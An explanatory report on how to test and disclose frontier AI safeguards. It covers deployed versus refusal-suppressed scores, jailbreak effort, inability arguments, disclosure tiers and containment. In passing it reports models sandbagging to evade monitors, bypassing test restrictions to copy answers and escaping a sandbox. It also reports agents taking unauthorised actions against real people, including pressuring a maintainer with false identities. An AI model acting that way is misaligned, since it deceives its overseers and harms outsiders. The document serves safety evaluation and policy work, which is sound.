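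### A low deployed score doesn't prove that safeguards are strong

Most capability benchmarks use undisguised questions, so a model that refuses them all has been shown only to refuse undisguised requests.

Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) depend heavily on the prompts. OpenAI measured how often the model avoided giving a prohibited answer to biology requests, first without and then with the automated monitors that interrupt dangerous conversations.

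| Prompts | Model alone | Model with monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from real use | 98.9% | Not given |
| Synthetic, easy | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Synthetic, hard | 48.1% | 92.3% |

The model failed more than half the time on the hard prompts, although the first row makes its own training look almost perfect. The monitors prevented about 85% of those failures. A safeguard test therefore needs to include difficult prompts and cover the whole product.

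Even a high refusal rate on difficult prompts may not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in eight attempts about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a classifier or a ban might stop the attacker first, but attackers can learn from their failures. Red-teaming takes this learning into account. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes it from benchmarks partly because human experts interact with the model and try to defeat its safeguards.

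The effort needed to bypass safeguards varies widely. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in one comparison, with the strongest safeguards requiring longer and more sophisticated attacks for some types of malicious request. Two products could both score zero on an ordinary benchmark even if one took 40 times as much effort to bypass.

### The gap doesn't measure safeguard strength

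As its formula shows, the gap depends on what the model knows as well as on what it refuses. A developer could therefore widen the gap by making the model more capable, without improving its safeguards. A developer could also shrink the gap by removing dangerous knowledge, which would make the model safer. The gap also doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

### What a separate safeguard test needs

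*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers test safeguards on shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and report how often the safeguards block harmless prompts. It also recommends reporting how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do.

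The score after a jailbreak is a third score, and it may fall between the other two because jailbreaks can make answers worse. Example-1, the invented model, scored 24% as deployed and 57% with its refusals suppressed. If a skilled team needed 40 hours to find a reliable jailbreak, and the model then scored 45%, readers would know how long the attack took and how well the model performed under it.

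For SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, biologists wrote 398 prompts that a public model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Across 52 models, refusals of the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, while every model answered at least 75% of the harmless ones. But SecureBio lists jailbreak tests and grading the quality of answers as future work, so BioTIER doesn't yet measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass or how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

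GovAI also wants a separate result for each major way a developer offers a model, since safeguards may differ between platforms and customers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos would need separate tests under this rule. When a developer relaxes restrictions for vetted researchers, GovAI recommends extra oversight to compensate.

GovAI also asks developers to specify how their safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse, and how they will reassess those safeguards after new findings. Safeguards can change quickly. Over three months, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% after Google added blocks at the interface, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less. A safeguard result therefore needs a date as well as a model name.

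The recommendations are only a partial standard. GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It has outlined how evaluators could assess all of these together, but calls the outline preliminary.

### Combining ability and safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer estimates the risk if it doesn't release the model and the risk if it does, accounting for how much the safeguards reduce it, then takes the difference. Both estimates depend on how much time an attack would take a novice and how many novices would be willing to spend that much time.

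Suppose an attack takes a novice 2,000 hours without AI and 800 with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours, the attack takes 900 hours in total and the safeguards have done little. If getting past them takes 1,500 hours, the total is 2,300 and the model saves the attacker no time. The refusal-suppressed score helps the developer estimate the 800 hours, and a safeguard test helps it estimate the time needed to get past the safeguards. The calculation uses neither the deployed score nor the gap between the two scores.

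### Is the refusal-suppressed score an upper bound?

A model may be capable of more than its score shows, even after its refusals are suppressed. OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's ability as a lower bound, because people keep finding better tools and prompts. The score may also be too low because the suppression method damaged the model or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected.

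A perfect score doesn't put an upper bound on a model's ability either. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the test couldn't measure how much more it could do. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the flaws during training, which would have inflated its score. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser engine, all made public more recently. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

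GPT-5.5 Instant refused or only partly answered some questions on the test of tacit biological knowledge, so OpenAI reported both the ordinary score and an upper limit that counted all of those responses as successes. The ordinary score was below the 80% expert baseline and the upper limit was just above it, so it is unclear whether the model matched the experts. The upper limit accounts only for refusals and partial answers on that test, and the model might score higher still with better tools.

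The refusal-suppressed score can also greatly overstate what users of the product will get. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 Instant's cyber tests at a higher reasoning effort than the product uses, to measure the model's maximum ability. The results justify caution about the model, but they don't show what it would do in an ordinary session.

### The argument from inability

If a model fails a dangerous task even without refusals, its developer may argue that it is too weak to cause the harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines this kind of argument as a claim that a system couldn't do the tasks even if nobody tried to prevent it. A low score from the deployed model, with its safeguards on, can't support this claim because the safeguards may have caused the failure.

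*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the premises of the argument:

1. A team of testers has identified how users or the model could cause unacceptable harm if there were no restrictions.
2. The testers have designed proxy tasks, and a model that can't do these tasks can't carry out the harmful plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on them.
4. Further training reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks.
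5. The model will remain unable to do them while it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The testers are good enough at finding harmful plans to compete with the users and the model.

The fourth premise is probably the easiest to get wrong. For example, training the sandbagging model Oak on other tasks failed to reveal its hidden hacking ability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists problems that can defeat an inability argument in cybersecurity. One is evidence that similar methods have failed to bring out an ability before, which should make a developer less confident in its own methods. Outside evaluators may have even more trouble supporting this premise. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time.

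The assumption that an open-weight model will stay incapable is just as fragile, because people can keep training their copies and connecting them to better tools. The developer of a hosted model controls most changes to it and can retest it after each one.

A model can score poorly on a proxy task and still help attackers who don't need the skill that the task measures. For example, gpt-oss fell well short of experts on laboratory troubleshooting but far outscored them on written questions about biological threats. Someone who already had the laboratory skills might have found those answers useful.

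OpenAI relied on an inability argument in April 2025, when it stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that such arguments would work for early systems and give way to arguments about safeguards as models improved. This shift has now happened for OpenAI's leading models in cybersecurity.

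The argument is still useful for weaker models. OpenAI didn't test whether GPT-5.5 Instant could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree, because it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests. This saves work but depends on the assessment of the stronger model being right.

### How scores affect release decisions

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, capability findings determine which safeguards a model needs, and safeguard findings determine whether OpenAI can release it. Staff summarise the capability tests in one report, which an internal Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. A second report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group also considers the risk from other companies' models, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who take the final decision.

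A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a model released despite a dangerous capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, which it then judged sufficient. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI made the release decision itself, and that decision depends heavily on how well the company had tested the safeguards.

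OpenAI has continued to change the process. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. By November, OpenAI was requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

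Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy set required safeguards and security measures for each capability level. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't meet the next level's requirements before a model reached that level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, ties capability findings less directly to a pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Its system cards assess whether models have dangerous capabilities, while the Risk Reports also weigh the safeguards and security around the models. Someone who reads only the system card may therefore learn what a model can do but not why Anthropic considers the remaining risk acceptable.

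### The case for publishing the higher score

A developer might object that publishing the refusal-suppressed score will alarm people about a product they can't use. If a headline says that a model scored 57% on a test of dangerous chemistry, many readers will assume that the public chatbot gives such answers. Such alarm can do harm. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how US officials reacted in 2026 to fears that people could get past Claude Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions, and public access resumed.

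But officials were worried about what a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the deployed model's score doesn't measure that. This is why SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety training. Publishing only the lower score can also hide a dangerous trend. On SecureBio's index of biological capabilities, some newer models score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more questions.

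The objection is a good reason to label the higher score clearly, but not to withhold it. OpenAI published Astra's results on the newer browser flaws with a note that they reflected special access, "not the default production configuration". Readers who also have the deployed score and the results of a jailbreak test can judge how much protection the public product adds.

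## Who gets the models and methods, and what is published?

An evaluator that publishes a refusal-suppressed score has to decide what else to publish with it. Example-1, the invented model, scored 57% without refusals. To check that score, an outsider would want the 200 chemistry questions, the model's answers, the retraining method and ideally the retrained model. Someone who planned to misuse the model would want the same things. This dual-use problem is easier to handle if the evaluator considers each item separately.

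### What each item could give away

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological safety tests warns of information hazards, where details help someone do harm, and attention hazards, where a report makes people more aware of how they could misuse AI. A high score measured with refusals suppressed is mostly an attention hazard, because it contains no instructions but can show an attacker which model is worth the effort.

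Test questions can be more revealing, because a good question about a weapon may identify the steps an attacker has to get right. Publishing them can also spoil the test. According to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), Kimi K3 bypassed one test environment's restrictions and copied the answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. SecureBio therefore keeps some of its tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on the private tasks with their scores on the others. A model that does much better on the others may have seen them before.

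The model's answers are often more dangerous to publish than the questions, because a correct answer to a dangerous question is information that the safeguards are meant to keep from users. Publishing the grades too would increase the danger by showing an attacker which answers to trust.

A suppression method can help with any dangerous request, not just those on the test. A jailbreak for a hosted model works for anyone with an account until the developer fixes it, while a retraining method is useful only to someone who has the model's weights (its parameters). The modified weights are the most dangerous to share, because anyone with suitable hardware could run them and ask anything without knowing how to suppress refusals, and nobody could recall the copies.

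The details that readers need most are among the least hazardous. If a report gives the numbers of questions, refusals and correct answers for both versions of the model, a reader can work out the bounds on each score and much of what caused the gap. Nobody could learn how to make anything from these counts, so fear of misuse is a poor reason to omit them, though it is a good reason to omit the answers themselves.

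### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests. Under this preliminary and deliberately cautious proposal, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. The last column below applies these levels to tests with refusals suppressed, which the Forum doesn't discuss separately.

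| Tier | Who gets the information | What belongs there | Likely place for details about refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, safe example tasks, main results and limitations | Both scores, refusal counts and the general type of suppression method |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation and "model enhancements" | A detailed account of how the evaluator suppressed refusals |
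| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguarding the model | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets | A working jailbreak for a named model, and the data used to retrain it |

The Forum calls elicitation techniques, such as further training and supporting software, "model enhancements". Many experts thought developers should disclose these techniques publicly, but the Forum didn't find enough agreement to put them in Tier 1, so they are in Tier 2. It suggests that developers could still publish general principles and an estimate of effort, such as the hours spent. Example-1's developer could therefore disclose that it spent 300 hours retraining the model to comply, and share the training settings only with trusted experts.

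Tier 1 allows more disclosure of results. The Forum recommends that public reports give models' benchmark accuracy and their general risk levels before and after mitigations. This is close to recommending that reports give scores from both before and after mitigations.

Specific vulnerabilities can move out of Tier 3 once the developer fixes them, or after a set period such as 12 months. For an open-weight model, a fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded, so the vulnerability might never be fully fixed.

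The right tier can also depend on the result. Some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can review the claim. This seems right, because a low score is weak evidence unless the evaluators tried hard to raise it. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk, which would leave readers knowing least about the most dangerous models. A sudden lack of detail could also reveal that a model had crossed the threshold. A developer could avoid this by publishing the same basic counts whatever the result.

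The tiers reflect the views of the Forum's member companies, which have a commercial interest in keeping their elicitation methods private. That interest is a reason to have someone else check what the companies leave out, even if the hazards are real.

### Letting an independent body see the rest

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, provides for such a check. A developer that considers a detail too sensitive to publish can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer then confirms in the report that it did this and includes a statement from that body, called an attestation. A report that follows this procedure isn't penalised under STREAM for omitting the detail. Developers may use the procedure for any information they reasonably believe it would be against the public interest to reveal, even if the standard doesn't mark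 it as sensitive.

Their examples of hazardous information include detailed guidance on acquiring chemical or biological weapons or completing critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. Refusal rates and control scores are a very different kind of information.

A redacted sample question can also let readers judge how demanding a test is without teaching them how to do the task. McCaslin and colleagues wrote one for an invented test and blacked out the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps. Readers can still see the type of task, roughly how many words are missing from the answer, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

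An attestation is only as informative as the checks behind it. If the independent body merely confirms that it received some files, readers learn very little. For Example-1, a useful statement might read:

> We examined all 200 questions, the retraining data and every reply from both versions of the model. We confirmed the number of refusals and regraded 50 replies, agreeing with the published grade on 48. We found nothing in the unpublished material that would make the reported scores misleading.

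The independent body also needs access to the model, and it can lose that access for reasons unrelated to its competence. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. AISI's director wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

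The US government then reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But this access depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A reporting system that relies on attestations therefore needs more than one body that can provide them.

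An attestation is also less convincing if the body that issues it keeps its methods secret. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, reports that the White House talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for testing models' cybersecurity risks but doesn't plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and the column acknowledges that secret tests don't inspire confidence. But it argues that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that the government has good reason to keep private what it learns about offensive cyber abilities. A government could still publish its general procedure and the number of tests it ran without revealing any attack.

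### What a developer may not redact

Developers may be tempted to use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. SecureBio's rules against this build on the AEF-1 standard for independent evaluators. SecureBio shows each report to the developer before publication, and the developer can identify confidential business information for redaction but has no authority to redact results to hide the model's performance or unfavourable findings.

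SecureBio withholds material that it considers hazardous. To decide what is hazardous, it checks whether the material falls within the set of requests that a public model should refuse under SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. When it redacts something, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

Developers could still use business confidentiality as a loophole, for example by claiming that their way of producing a helpful-only model is a trade secret. Under SecureBio's rules, that claim could justify removing a description of the method, but not the score or the fact that the model was helpful-only.

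Many outside reviewers have less freedom to publish. For instance, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss study. Readers of any outside review should therefore look for a statement of who could change the text and on what grounds.

### OpenAI's choice with gpt-oss

The study by Wallace and colleagues is an example of partial disclosure. They described in general terms how they trained gpt-oss to comply and reported the effect of each change, but did not release the modified weights.

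OpenAI's researchers considered the objection that their account might teach attackers how to suppress refusals. They judged that this concern didn't outweigh the benefits of transparency, because they had shared only high-level details. Someone who reads that OpenAI rewarded compliance still has to collect suitable data, set up the training and avoid damaging the model. Releasing the weights would have made that work unnecessary. It would also have given people the version with extra biology training, which required specialist data and, according to the researchers, more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

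OpenAI disclosed more about its training data than the Frontier Model Forum recommends. The Forum would keep private the specific data that makes a model better at a biology benchmark, but Wallace and colleagues named the public datasets they used and described their internal ones in general terms. Naming the public datasets probably revealed little, since anyone looking for biology data could find them, and it helps readers judge whether the training data overlapped with the tests.

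Without the weights, outsiders couldn't verify the results. An independent body could have provided much of this verification by running a sample of the tests on the modified model under OpenAI's supervision.

### Does secrecy still help when methods are public?

People can already remove refusals from open-weight models without OpenAI's help. Wallace and colleagues point to downloadable "uncensored" versions of many such models and to extensive published research on disabling refusals. If attackers already have a method, describing it in general terms adds little risk, and withholding that description mostly hurts readers.

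The argument is much weaker for a new or improved method. Far more people can use a method that takes an hour on a home computer than one that takes a specialist team a month. A method that does less damage to the model's abilities also leaves an attacker with a more capable model. Evaluators and attackers both want to remove every refusal without doing such damage, so the better an elicitation method works, the stronger the case for restricting its details.

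Secrecy also protects hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the developer of a hosted model can still fix a weakness. AISI's specialists share the jailbreaks they find with the companies, which try to block them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, describes the team getting a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The Times agreed not to name the chatbot, so readers learned that the safeguards had failed and roughly how the team had worked, but not which product to try.

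An evaluator should decide what to publish by considering how much it would add to the methods attackers already have. Naming a well-known type of training probably adds very little, so the report should name it. If the evaluator has found settings that work much better than the published ones, it should share them only with people who need them to run or check evaluations. But smaller evaluators outside the trusted networks will then use worse methods and may underestimate what the models they test can do.

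### When a test reaches real people

Running the test can also cause harm, because evaluators who remove a model's safeguards must rely on other barriers to contain it, and these may fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, they escaped through a software vulnerability.

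AISI's incident later that month involved no escape. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given AI agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

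In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer caught the code and rejected it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

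GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. AISI tested Mythos 5 in 43 runs, so the rate was about 21%. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would take such actions, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

Switching off the classifiers was only part of the problem. Some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI relied on general security monitoring and had no system designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

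AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026 it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. The incident report had promised that staff would have to justify such access instead of granting it by default.
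- It introduced monitoring that watches evaluations as they run, which it had promised would be able to flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed the design of its evaluations and their environments. It had promised to assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and to check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. According to InfoCom, they also want an international body to set containment standards and organisations to record and disclose failures. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for training its most advanced models. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave models limited internet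 access. OpenAI has also concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and now monitors its most advanced models in most settings.

Disconnecting a model from the internet makes tests safer but may lower its scores. A model that can't download a tool may fail a task that an attacker's copy could complete. Evaluators can limit this effect by putting the necessary tools inside the test environment. They should also state whether internet access was open, restricted or off. If scores fell after AISI's changes, for example, the cause might be the new controls rather than a weaker model.

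Good records also matter because faults can come to light months later. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through test environments run by another company. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out later whether a faulty configuration affected their tests. The same records would help show whether a published score came from a model with its classifiers on or off.

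### Keeping helpful-only models secure

A helpful-only model creates a risk even when nobody is testing it. Thieves who stole an ordinary model's weights could train away its refusals, so stealing a helpful-only copy would mainly save them time and effort. A helpful-only model would help someone who can only send requests much more, because it will comply without a jailbreak. Developers therefore have to control who can use the model as carefully as they protect its weights.

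The most relevant public guidance appears to be a set of ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance covers highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones "with reduced safeguards", a description that fits many helpful-only models. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains, organisations should:

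- give an agent only the access it needs for its task;
- let it connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway;
- pay particular attention to any route by which someone could copy the weights or run the model unmonitored;
- test these controls before relying on them;
- start or resume an evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

These practices are mainly for containing agents and are less useful for deciding who should have a helpful-only model, or for how long. A developer could host the model on its own machines, give named testers access for a fixed period and log every request. The testers would never hold the weights, and the developer could investigate suspicious use.

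A developer that logs every request can read an independent evaluator's test questions and might train its next model on them. SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations and doesn't give them the solutions to its private tests. It also reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate. An evaluator that declines a test for this reason should disclose this, since readers might otherwise assume that the model passed.

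### What to publish and what to hold back

The table applies these considerations to a typical test with refusals suppressed. An unusually dangerous result might justify holding back more.

| Item | Treatment | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, refusal counts, control scores and the versions tested | Publish | Nothing |
| General type of suppression method, hours spent, safeguards switched off and internet access | Publish | The details needed to repeat the test exactly |
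| Example questions | Publish harmless or redacted ones | A full picture of what the test demands |
| Complete set of dangerous questions | Share with trusted evaluators, and keep some entirely private | The chance to judge whether the questions measure the danger |
| Detailed suppression methods and training settings | Share with trusted evaluators if they improve on public methods | The chance to reproduce the result or see whether a better method would raise the score |
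| Working jailbreak for a named model | Give it to the developer, and publish a general account after a fix | Early warning that a particular product is vulnerable |
| Answers to dangerous questions, with their grades | Withhold, but let an independent body check them | The chance to check the grading |
| Modified weights | Withhold, but allow supervised tests | The chance to rerun the test or try new questions |
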